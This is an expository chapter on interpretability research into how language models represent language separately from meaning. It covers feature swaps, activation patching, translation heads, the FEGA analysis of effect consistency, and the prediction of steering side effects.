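A feature that makes a model write French should do so no matter which word it is translating. Steering with language features tests this only loosely, because a sentence can stay on topic even if many of its words change. A stricter test changes the language and the meaning separately and then together, to check whether the effect of one depends on the other.

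### Crossing language with meaning

In the toy model with four tokens, this takes four runs, with the French feature on or off and the "large" feature on or off. Let $y_{11}$ be the quantity of interest with both features on, $y_{10}$ with only the French feature on, $y_{01}$ with only the "large" feature on, and $y_{00}$ with neither. The French feature's effect is $y_{11} - y_{01}$ when the "large" feature is on and $y_{10} - y_{00}$ when it is off. The average of the two is its *main effect*:

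$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{11} - y_{01}) + (y_{10} - y_{00})\big]$$

The "large" feature's main effect is the same formula with $y_{10}$ and $y_{01}$ exchanged. The *interaction* measures how much the French feature's effect changes when the "large" feature comes on:

$$y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

| Quantity | Both on | Only French | Only "large" | Neither | Language effect | Meaning effect | Interaction |
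|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "grand" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| "Grand" minus "big" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "grand" | −0.18 | −0.82 | −0.74 | −1.39 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Probability of "grand" | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The two features interact in probability but not in logits. In this model, the probability of "grand" is the probability of a French word times the probability of a word meaning "large". The French feature raises the first probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and the "large" feature raises the second from 0.50 to 0.95. The interaction is the product of the two increases, 0.38 × 0.45, or about 0.17. Translation accuracy, like any score that requires both the right language and the right meaning, has the same kind of interaction.

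An interaction in the logits is better evidence that the model itself combines the two features, as in the earlier example of a later unit that needs both.

In a real model, researchers can replace the features of a French request with those of a German one instead of removing them. Each of the four runs then has a different right answer, such as "grand", "groß", "chien" or "Hund", and researchers should record the logits of all four words in every run. Recording only the top answer can hide an interaction, because the right word's logit can be slightly higher than the others in one run and much higher in another.

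### Opposites in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, changed language and meaning separately in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used three prompts with the same meaning:

- The opposite of "small" is "
- Le contraire de "petit" est "
- "小"的反义词是"

The model continues with "big", "grand" and "大". Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for each prompt and divided the task into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and a language. They then swapped the features for one part at a time:

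| Part changed | Location of the features | Source of the new features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | An English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, the token for "small" | The English prompt with "hot" instead of "small" | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, last token | A prompt in another language | An opposite of "small" in the new language |

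The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts, but with them swapped in, the model still answered the French prompt in French and the Chinese prompt in Chinese. The features therefore changed the meaning of the answers without changing their language. In the operation swap, the later "say large" features also became less active while earlier features stayed the same, as the graphs predicted.

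The three graphs have a similar structure. Features for "small" and for opposites lead to "say large" features that are active in all three languages. Meanwhile, features that respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language, together with other signs of that language, activate features for saying "large" in that language. These then promote "grand" or "大".

The shared features don't have equal influence in every language. Of 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 of those 20 had too little influence to survive pruning on at least one prompt.

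English also has a privileged place. The multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on "big" and "large" than on the corresponding words in other languages, which depend more on language-specific output features. The English quotation-mark features promote the English answer mainly indirectly, by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress it. One of these quotation-mark features most strongly inhibits a feature that promotes words for "large" in Romance languages and suppresses them in other languages, especially English.

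Suppose the multilingual features add 3 to the score of "big" and 2 to the score of "grand", while a Romance feature adds 2 to "grand" and subtracts 2 from "big". If an English quotation-mark feature keeps the Romance feature off, "big" leads by 1. Removing the quotation-mark feature activates the Romance feature, and "grand" leads by 3. The quotation-mark feature therefore determines the output language without directly affecting the score of either word.

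Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model represents meanings in a multilingual way but treats English as its default output. Harrasse and colleagues found something similar in a small model trained on 90% English text. Some of its attribution graphs had no late group of English features, even though the model was writing English.

The antonym graphs also did not show the step that Kamath and colleagues later traced, in which features for opposites change where attention heads attend. Suppressing adjective features at the attended token also made "grand" less likely, but less so than suppressing the "opposite" features did.

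Arora and colleagues repeated the antonym study on individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with 54 prompts covering six words in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons whose contributions strongly distinguished one language from the others, and tens that distinguished a particular word or a quality such as temperature. They found no neuron that represented "opposite" on every prompt, and none that controlled the output language by itself. Some of the language neurons may respond only to the wording of the prompts. One that separated English perfectly from the other languages responds to the word "Answer", which every English prompt contains.

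### What unnaturally strong interventions prove

The swap from antonyms to synonyms required activations far outside the normal range. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt. The answer began to change at about four times that activation, and this crossover point was fairly consistent across the three languages.

The experiment is good evidence that these features can cause the model to give a synonym, and that later layers can express the result in any of the three languages. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce a correct French synonym. The similar crossover points suggest that the operation and the language don't interact much, although comparing the logits in all the runs would test this more directly.

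The experiment is much weaker evidence about what the features do at their normal strength. Suppose the antonym leads the synonym by 8 logits and the response to the swap is linear. If the synonym catches up only at four times normal strength, a swap at normal strength would reduce the lead by only 2. The remaining 6 would have to come from something the swap didn't change, such as other features for opposites or the dictionary's reconstruction error. This is only a rough guide because real models aren't linear. A strong edit can also make later layers respond in ways they never would on ordinary text.

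Plotting the logits at every strength from zero to six would make the experiment more informative. A normal-strength swap that moved the contrast in the right direction without changing the answer would be better evidence about the model's usual behavior than a sixfold swap that changed the answer.

### How many features do languages share?

Lindsey and colleagues also measured sharing on longer texts. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active features for two versions, their overlap is

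$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is called *intersection over union*. For example, two sets of 100 features with 40 in common have an overlap of 40/160, or 0.25. Lindsey and colleagues compared translations of the same paragraph with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the middle layers were shared much more than those near the beginning and end. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese.

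This measure is sensitive to text length. Suppose each of a model's many features has a 10% chance of being active in any sentence, independently in each language. The expected overlap is about 0.05 for one sentence. Over ten sentences, each feature has a 65% chance of being active at least once, and the overlap rises to about 0.48, although the features have nothing to do with the meaning. A baseline of unrelated texts is therefore useful only if those texts are equally long.

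In Anthropic's September 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee reported that overlap did increase with length. To find out whether accidental activations were responsible, they compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with their French translations. First and last sentences are about equally long on average, so accidental activations should affect both equally. Overlap tended to be higher for the last sentences. For unrelated paragraphs, it tended to be higher for the first sentences, so last sentences aren't just more alike in general.

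Jermyn and Gurnee think the model builds a richer representation of the meaning as it reads more of the text. They present the result as preliminary, but if they are right, a model may share more between languages than short prompts such as the antonym questions show.

The training data also affects overlap. As Harrasse and colleagues increased the share of English in training, the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages had an overlap of 89% with one another.

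All these figures describe only which features are active, not whether a shared feature has the same effect in each language.

### Moving a language or a concept between prompts

Copying whole activations from another prompt requires neither the dictionary nor unnaturally high strengths. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to change language and meaning separately in Llama 2 7B. In their main example, the model has to translate "book" from German into Italian in one prompt and "lemon" from French into Chinese in another. Each prompt begins with five examples of the task.

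They copied the activation at the last token of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time. They then measured the probabilities of all four combinations of concept and output language, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts:

| Layer copied | Most likely answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | Language |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | Language and concept |

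The last token therefore seems to acquire the output language before the concept. The result for the later layers is less informative because copying the whole activation near the end of the model may just copy the answer.

To get the missing combination, "book" in Chinese, Dumas and colleagues copied activations at the last token of the word to be translated, from one layer onward. When they started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, the model was very likely to answer with the Chinese word for "book". *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found that copying had to start early in an English–Japanese model. This is probably because by the later layers, the prompt's last token has already collected the original word's meaning.

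Dumas and colleagues then asked whether the concept they had moved was independent of its language. An activation for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ can be written as

$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell + r_{C,\ell}$$

where $z_C$ is common to all languages, $z_\ell$ is common to all concepts, and $r_{C,\ell}$ is an interaction, specific to that concept in that language. If most of the meaning were in $r_{C,\ell}$, averaging a concept's activations over several languages should produce a confusing mixture. In fact, averaging over five pairs of languages made the correct Chinese word more likely. Averaging over different examples in the same two languages didn't help. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B, also improved when the average covered several languages.

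This is good evidence that $z_C$ is enough for the model to translate the word. It doesn't show that the interaction is zero, because averaging over languages also reduces the interaction.

Some of the improvement occurs simply because averaging clarifies ambiguous words and stops the model from copying words it should translate. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, using 256 pairs of concepts, and examined the answers by hand. The French word "avocat" can mean either "lawyer" or "avocado". Without patching, the model translated it as "avocado", but with an averaged activation it gave the expected answer, "attorney". Few other languages use one word for both, so the average supplied information missing from the French prompt. Averaging also led the model to translate words it had previously copied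 unchanged, such as "tour" ("tower").

Körner and colleagues still found strong evidence of shared concepts, which appeared early in training. For most pairs of languages, patching worked at least as well as ordinary translation. They also counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, whereas Dumas and colleagues used the probability of the word's first token, which other words can share.

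### Changing the grammar of a translation

Grammatical features provide another test, because a feature for plurals should favor "were" in English and "étaient" in French. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using text in 23 languages. They trained simple classifiers to detect properties such as gender, number and tense from the activations in layer 16. For each property and language, they used gradients to find the 32 SAE features that most influenced the classifier.

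Up to half of these features were the same in different languages. One was among the most influential in all 15 of the studied languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing the most widely shared quarter of the multilingual features from Llama lowered the classifiers' average accuracy to 64%, and removing all of them lowered it only to 61%. However, Brinkmann and colleagues trained the SAEs mostly on English, so the SAEs may have lacked features for grammar specific to other languages, which would make sharing look more common than it is.

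A feature that influences a classifier may not influence what the model writes, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They then ran the finished translations through the model again without any intervention and used the classifiers to check whether the grammar had changed. Changing one feature often changed the intended property, such as present tense to past, though it often failed for some properties. It rarely affected the other grammatical properties they checked.

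These edits needed activations well above the normal maximum and separate tuning for each property and language, and some produced nonsense. They show that one feature can affect grammar in several languages, but the separate tuning is a reason to doubt that its effect is equally strong in each. The test for side effects covered only grammar, so a translation could pass even if some of its content had changed.

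### Attention heads for the language, the task and the concept

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar division among attention heads when models translated whole sentences. Their prompts contained five example translations and a new sentence, with no instructions. They altered the examples in two ways:

- To hide the target language, they replaced the translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages.
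- To hide the fact that the task was translation, they replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language.

They then restored each head's average output from normal prompts and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token rose. Across 20 translation directions, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total.

The top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for translation had an intersection over union of 0.13, so about 23% of each group was also in the other. Two random groups of that size would share about 5%, so the groups are mostly separate but overlap more than they would by chance.

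The translation heads probably carry the task, like the features that start translation, rather than the meaning of a particular sentence. Lasnier and colleagues describe these heads as preserving the sentence's meaning, but the altered prompts still ended with the original sentence, so its meaning was still available. The prompts lacked evidence that the model should translate it.

To test the heads, Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence with no examples or instructions and added the average outputs of 1% of its heads from each group. The model then translated about as well as it did with instructions. They didn't need to amplify these averages, so the result is better evidence about the heads' normal role than a sixfold intervention would be. Adding the outputs of only one group worked poorly. BLEU would show a strong interaction like this even if the groups worked independently,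 because a good translation needs both the right language and the right content.

They also combined language outputs from one translation direction with translation outputs from another. Quality stayed about the same, except for languages the model handles badly, such as Wolof. So the signal to translate seems to be largely the same across target languages.

Removing the heads showed the effect of English again. When the model translated from English, removing just 1% of the language heads made it mix several languages in one sentence instead of keeping to the target language. It still wrote English without those heads when translating into English, but removing the translation heads in that direction did much more damage.

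*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) comes closer to separating language from a particular meaning. It studies a model that names shapes in images in different languages. Copying the outputs of 16 language heads from another run changed the language 95.3% of the time and never changed the shape. Other heads, called gaze heads, carry information about the shape. Copying their outputs from a run in the same language changed the shape 86.8% of the time, and copying them from a run in another language never changed the output language. Copying the outputs of 32 random heads never changed the shape and changed the language only 0.3% of the time.

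## How one feature's effect differs from prompt to prompt

Most of the results so far are averages over many prompts, which can hide differences in what a feature does on each prompt. Removing a French feature might lower the logit of "grand" on one prompt and "chien" on another. It might also push the model towards English on one prompt and Spanish on the next. In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), a method for measuring this variation. They found that almost no features change the logits in the same direction every time. A language feature could still have a consistent effect on the balance between French and English, because that balance can change in the same way on every prompt even when the individual logits change differently.

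### Why a fixed direction has varying effects

Removing a feature subtracts $a\,d$ from the residual stream, where $a$ is its activation and $d$ its direction. The direction is the same on every prompt, so at that layer only the length of the edit varies. What happens to the logits depends on how later layers respond. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses a linear approximation for small steering edits. For removal it becomes

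$$\Delta z \approx -a\,J(x)\,d$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the residual stream when the model reads prompt $x$. The rest of the prompt affects the attention patterns, the normalization and which MLP neurons are active, so $J(x)$ changes even though $d$ doesn't. Large edits complicate this further, because the edit itself can switch neurons on or off.

Suppose a model has six tokens, three French and three English. A French feature directly adds 1 to the logit of every French token. It also feeds three later units, each of which needs both French and a particular meaning, and which add 2 to "grand", "chien" or "maison" (house). Removing the feature then has these effects:

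| Meaning requested | grand | chien | maison | big | dog | house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Big" | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Dog" | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "House" | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct effect is the same in every row. The effect through later layers is always on the right answer, so its column changes from row to row.

### Describing the effect cloud

For each prompt on which a feature is active, Hoang and colleagues run the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, then subtract the logits with the feature from the logits without it. The resulting vectors, one per prompt, form the feature's *effect cloud*. They keep at most 64 prompts per feature and don't classify a cloud with fewer than eight usable effects.

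FEGA splits each effect $\Delta_i$ into a size and a direction:

$$m_i = \lVert \Delta_i \rVert, \qquad v_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{m_i}$$

It then averages the similarity between the directions over all pairs of prompts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A value of 1 means that removing the feature changes the logits in the same direction every time. In the toy example, each effect has length $\sqrt{9+1+1}$, or about 3.32, and any two have a dot product of 7. Each pair therefore has a similarity of 7/11, so $C$ is about 0.64. Doubling the size of one effect wouldn't change $C$.

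A low average could come from a simple pattern. If a feature raises German words on half of the prompts and lowers the same words on the other half, the opposite effects partly cancel in $C$, even though they all lie on one line. FEGA therefore puts the similarities in a matrix and uses its eigenvalues to calculate how much of the variation lies along each dimension. In the toy cloud, the three dimensions account for 76%, 12% and 12% of the variation.

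FEGA tests for the following patterns in order and uses the first that fits. The table gives the main requirements.

| Pattern | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| One direction | $C$ is at least 0.80 |
| One axis with both signs | One dimension holds at least 80%, with at least 15% of effects on each side |
| Several directions | Two to four stable groups, each with an average similarity of at least 0.70 |
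| Low-dimensional span | Two, three, four or eight dimensions hold at least 90% |
| Low-dimensional variation around an average | Two to four dimensions hold at least 80% of what remains after subtracting the average direction |

If no pattern fits, FEGA can report a partial match, such as a cloud that is nearly one-dimensional but fits neither of the first two patterns. It labels a cloud diffuse if the effects spread over many dimensions, and undefined if the cloud meets none of these descriptions. The toy cloud fails the first two tests, and its three effects are too few for the other tests to be informative, since any three vectors fit in three dimensions.

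### The recurring translation features

Hoang and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B with three dictionaries for the residual stream after layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. The ReLU dictionary sets negative activations to zero. The TopK dictionary keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. The Matryoshka Batch TopK dictionary sets this limit across a batch of tokens and nests smaller dictionaries inside the full one.

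Four of the five tasks used by Hoang and colleagues give the model examples in the prompt. The model has to copy a word from an earlier sequence, assign labels to groups of words, apply rules about invented categories, or translate a word. The copying, labelling and translation tasks come from *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025). Each task has 50,000 prompts in 1,000 families, and the prompts in a family share the same examples or rule. Hoang and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token.

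A feature counted as recurring within a task if, at the last token of the prompt, it was active on at least 90% of all prompts and on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the families. Since the correct answers vary, this rule selects shared features.

They then removed all the translation features together:

| Dictionary | Features removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy with matched controls |
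|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 27 | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| TopK | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |
| Matryoshka | 16 | 66.0% | 97.5% |

Accuracy before removal was 100% because of how the prompts were chosen. The controls are averages over 20 sets of features, matched in number, frequency and strength. The recurring features clearly help with translation, but the model still translated between 66% and 90% of the words correctly without them. Labelling depended much more on its recurring features, and removing nine TopK features cut accuracy to 18.4%.

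Accuracy alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have lost the target language and answered "apple" instead of "Apfel", or kept the language but lost the meaning and answered "Birne" (pear). The features might also have helped the model recognize that it should translate at all.

### Few features have one consistent effect

The fifth task uses RAVEL, a benchmark for separating facts about the same thing. For example, researchers try to make the model say that Paris is in Japan instead of France, without changing its answers about the city's language or continent. Hoang and colleagues trained a mask to choose which SAE features to swap between prompts.

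They call features from this task *value-like*, because they carry stable information such as a country. Features from the copying, labelling and rule tasks are *pointer-like*, because they support an operation whose answer depends on the prompt. The names come from programming, where a pointer gives the location of a value. Translation is a mixture of the two, because the prompt sets the task but the words must already be stored in the model.

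This table gives the share of features in each class. The first two columns combine all three dictionaries, and a feature counts once for each task in which it appears. The RAVEL columns leave out features with too few usable effects.

| Class | Four in-context tasks (239) | Translation only (57) | RAVEL, ReLU (7,715) | RAVEL, TopK (1,167) | RAVEL, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1.3% | 0% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
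| One axis with both signs | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Several directions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Low-dimensional, including partial matches | 1.3% | 0% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 43.9% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Undefined | 66.5% | 56.1% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

The clearest result is that recurring features rarely had one consistent direction. Only three of the 239 did, and none of those three were translation features. The evidence that pointer-like effects are diffuse is weaker. Hoang and colleagues call them overwhelmingly diffuse among features with a defined geometry, and 74 of those 80 features fit that description, but two-thirds of all the features have no defined geometry.

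Some clouds may also look inconsistent because the individual effects are tiny. FEGA keeps any effect longer than $10^{-12}$ and scales it to length 1, so a prompt on which removing the feature barely matters counts as much as one on which it changes the answer. The accuracy test doesn't rule out tiny individual effects, because it removed the features together. If several features do the same job, removing just one could have little effect, and rounding could influence the direction of that small effect. Repeating the analysis with only the larger effects would help check this.

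### Are value-like features really more structured?

Value-like features had low-dimensional effects much more often, but part of the difference may come from how Hoang and colleagues chose and classified the features. The recurring features are active on nearly every prompt in their task, while many RAVEL features are active on only a few. About 40% of the selected ReLU features had too few usable effects to classify, and the share was higher for the other two dictionaries.

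Small samples make low-dimensional structure easier to find. If a feature has exactly eight effects, all at right angles to one another, eight dimensions hold 100% of the variation even though the effects have nothing in common. FEGA treats the ninth dimension as empty, so the cloud passes every requirement for an eight-dimensional span. With 64 unrelated effects, eight dimensions would hold only 12.5% of the variation, and the cloud would fail. FEGA marks results from fewer than 32 prompts as exploratory at best, but it doesn't change their labels. Comparing the two kinds of feature at the same number of prompts would remove the advantage that small samples give.

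The correct answer also varies more for some features than for others. A feature for France is probably active mostly on prompts about French cities, where the answer is always "France". A feature that helps with translation is active whether the answer is "Apfel" or "Ring". Hoang and colleagues give this as the likely reason pointer-like effects vary, and it is plausible. They could test it by collecting translation prompts with different examples but the same answer. If a feature's effects are similar across those prompts, the changing answer was the main source of variation. If they are still unrelated, the feature's role probably changes in some other way.

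None of the recurring features was also in the RAVEL set, although some overlap would be expected by chance in the ReLU dictionary, where the RAVEL set contains about a fifth of all features. The lack of overlap may be due more to the two selection methods than to the model keeping the two kinds of feature separate. The 90% rule selects for features that are always active. But if a feature is equally active on every prompt, swapping its activation between prompts can't change an answer, so there is no reason for the RAVEL mask to include it.

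### Target language or translation format?

It isn't clear that the recurring translation features represent a target language. Niu and colleagues built their task from 200 common words in English, German, Spanish and Italian. Hoang and colleagues say that each prompt family has a fixed source and target language, but the only pair they name is English–German.

Which features pass the 90% rule depends heavily on the choice of pairs. If every family translated from English into German, a German output feature could easily pass. If the families covered all 12 directions between the four languages equally, German would be the target in only a quarter of them, and a feature active only for German output would fail. The rule would then select features for things that all the prompts share, such as the layout of the examples or that an answer comes next.

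The overlap between tasks supports the second reading for at least some features. In the Matryoshka dictionary, the 16 translation features and the 14 labelling features have an intersection over union of 0.36, so they share eight features. Half of the translation features are also active on a task that involves no translation. These shared features may respond to a prompt made of examples and answers, or help with in-context learning more generally.

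Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, found a similar division in an earlier model, Gemma-1 2B. They averaged the model's activations at the arrow in prompts such as "hot → cold" to get a vector for each task. They then adjusted each vector's SAE decomposition to use as few features as possible while still helping the model perform the task when the result was added to a prompt without examples. These features usually helped with one task when added alone, but those from translation tasks often helped with other translation tasks too.

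They examined the strongest features by hand and found that translation tasks shared a general translation feature, so they concluded that the model must encode the particular language separately. About 90% of their task features' activation was on the arrow, immediately before the answer. A general translation feature would pass the 90% rule of Hoang and colleagues whatever the languages involved. It would also be unlikely to make one fixed set of words more likely across prompts.

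It is easy to separate the two possibilities by checking which features stay active on two new prompts. The first keeps the layout and the source word but changes the target from German to Italian. The second asks for German in an ordinary sentence, with no list of examples. A German output feature should be inactive on the first prompt and active on the second, while a layout feature should do the opposite.

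### What raw logits leave in the measurement

FEGA's centering step subtracts the average direction over prompts, not the average logit over tokens, so it doesn't remove the uniform shift that softmax ignores. Suppose removing a feature in the six-token model lowers only the right answer's logit, by 2. Effects on prompts with different answers then have a cosine similarity of 0. If removal also lowers every logit by 4, the similarity rises to 0.97, although the extra shift doesn't change the probabilities. Subtracting each effect's mean over tokens gives a similarity of −0.20 with or without the shift.

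This omission probably doesn't explain why so few features had consistent effects. If uniform shifts dominated the clouds, all the effects would lie close to one line, and FEGA would report either one direction or one axis with both signs, but both results were rare. Uniform shifts could still explain some of the few features that appeared consistent.

The correction is simple. FEGA calculates similarities from vectors stored just before the unembedding, using the matrix $G = W_U^\top W_U$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding. Replacing it with

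$$\tilde{G} = G - |V|\,\bar{u}\,\bar{u}^\top$$

removes the mean logit from every effect, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $\bar{u}$ is the average unembedding vector. This requires no further runs of the model. It isn't a perfect match for the probabilities in Gemma 2, because that model compresses large logits before applying softmax and FEGA measures them before the compression. In one validation sample, the compression changed the measured differences by up to 1.44 logits.

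Another problem is that raw similarity gives every token the same weight, however unlikely. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the logits of the same ten plausible French words by 3 on every prompt, and changes all the other logits by about 0.1 in ways unrelated across prompts. The ten words contribute $10 \times 3^2 = 90$ to the squared length of each effect, and the other tokens contribute about 2,560. The similarity between two prompts is then only about 0.03, even though the logits of the plausible words changed identically. Weighting tokens by their probability would bring the measure closer to what the model writes, but the weights would then differ between prompts.

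### Diffuse in logits, consistent in language

A feature's effects can vary widely across prompts and still shift the choice of language by the same amount each time. In the six-token table, removing the French feature lowers the mean French logit by 5/3 relative to the mean English logit on every prompt. Without the direct effect, removal would lower only the correct answer's logit, by 2. The average similarity between effects would be 0, but the French–English difference would still fall by 2/3 on every prompt. With thousands of possible answers instead of three, the effects would spread over thousands of dimensions, but the change in the French–English difference would be just as consistent.

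With a real vocabulary, an effect on a single word would barely change the difference between mean logits, so this test should compare the two languages' total probabilities instead.

Steering experiments give some reason to expect consistency at this level. By steering a single feature, Chou and colleagues made Gemma-2-9B respond in French to most open-ended prompts, even though each prompt called for different words. The feature must have pushed the model toward French fairly consistently in the situations they tested. But they chose it for its association with French, whereas the features in the FEGA experiment may mark only the format of the prompt.

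For FEGA, the test would use prompts with several target languages and record three quantities for each removal: the log-odds of the target language against the source language, the log-odds of the target language against a third language, and the probability of the right word among words in the target language. A German output feature should affect the first two whenever German is the target. A general translation feature might favor whichever language the prompt requests, so its effect would look inconsistent when measured as German against English but consistent when measured as target against source. A feature that helps only with meaning should mainly affect the third.

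Researchers have to choose these contrasts before looking at the effects, because with 256,000 tokens it is easy to find some combination on which almost any feature looks consistent. Matched control features should go through the same test, because any damage to a correct translation tends to lower the right answer relative to its competitors.

### Predicting stability and side effects

In June 2026, Duan tested whether researchers can predict how consistently a feature will act without first steering it on many prompts. The study used 300 features in each of four models and short passages from Wikipedia. Steering added one unit of the feature's direction at the last token. If $\Delta_i$ is the logit change on prompt $i$ and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change, *effect stability* is

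$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta})\right|$$

Duan also reported a version without the absolute value, so that opposite effects count as inconsistent. *Collateral spread* measures how many features in a later layer change noticeably. The main version counts the features whose activation changes by more than 0.05 and divides the average count by the average size of the logit change.

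The predictions used statistics available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary, how often it is active with other features, and its direct effects on the logits. For the version of stability that keeps signs, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.55 for GPT-2 Small, 0.59 for Pythia-70M, 0.40 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B. In all four models, these predictions were better than predictions from activation frequency alone.

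Duan then used the predictions to choose "clean" and "messy" groups of 25 to 32 features each and tested them on new text. Clean features should have higher stability and lower collateral spread:

| Model | Layers after the edit | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
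| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Stability differed significantly between the groups only in Pythia and GPT-2, and collateral spread differed significantly only in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. Gemma's clean features were slightly less stable than its messy ones, though this could be due to chance. The predictions for Gemma's absolute stability had already failed before this test, with a correlation of 0.03. Hoang and colleagues studied the same Gemma model and layer, so there is no good way yet to identify the few consistent features there without intervening on them.

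Overall stability was high with one layer after the edit, moderate with four, and low with 13 or 15. This would be expected if later layers make the effects diverge, but the models also differ in size and dictionary, and one unit of steering isn't equally strong in each. Steering at several depths in the same model would be a cleaner test.

Duan's stability numbers aren't directly comparable with FEGA's average similarity, because Duan measures cosine with the mean and FEGA measures similarity between pairs. When effects are equally large and the sample is big, an average cosine with the mean of 0.2 corresponds to an average pairwise similarity of about $0.2^2$, or 0.04. FEGA's threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a cosine with the mean of about 0.89, so even the clean Gemma and Llama features are far from having one consistent direction.

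Collateral spread could count a language feature's intended effect as a side effect. If a French feature works by activating later features such as "say 'grand'" and "say 'chien'", amplifying it should change many later features. The measure would be more useful here if it separated later features that promote French from unrelated ones.

### Crowded features can be easier to steer

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) examined how strongly a feature must be steered to change a model's behavior. The paper studied features associated with refusing requests and found, for each one, the smallest steering strength, from a fixed list ranging up to 20, that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points.

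They compared this strength with *neighbor density*, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and the 50 nearest directions in its dictionary. The table gives the rank correlations between the two among features that reached the target. Negative values mean that features with higher neighbor density tended to need less steering.

| Model | Layer | Depth in model | Correlation |
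|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 77% | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 85% | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 92% | −0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 48% | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 86% | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 47% | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 72% | −0.22 |

The Gemma results are for dictionaries with about 16,000 features. A dictionary four times as large gave a correlation of −0.44 at layer 20 of the 2B model, so the relationship isn't limited to one dictionary size. It didn't hold in Qwen3-8B, where the correlation was close to zero among features that reached the target.

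These correlations can help decide which features to try first, but they don't give the strength to use. Regressions on the geometric measures explained at most 7% of the variation in the required strength. Khan and colleagues also tested only a few strengths, so many features shared the same required strength. Their refusal detector missed about 42% of refusals in a sample, which adds noise and probably makes the required strengths look too high.

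The proposed explanation for this relationship is that features overlap. Moving the residual stream by 5 along one feature's direction also moves it by 2 along any direction whose cosine similarity with the first is 0.4. If the neighboring features also encourage refusal, they help reach the target. In the 9B model at layer 20, the neighbors of easily steered features were on average more than three times as aligned with the general refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

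By the same account, a French feature surrounded by other French features should need little steering, but one surrounded by Spanish and Italian features might respond just as easily and produce the wrong language. Khan and colleagues didn't test for side effects, but in Duan's GPT-2 results, features in crowded regions tended to disturb more later features. The features that need the least steering may therefore also be the hardest to control. Checking this requires measuring, in the same model, how much steering each feature needs and what side effects it has.
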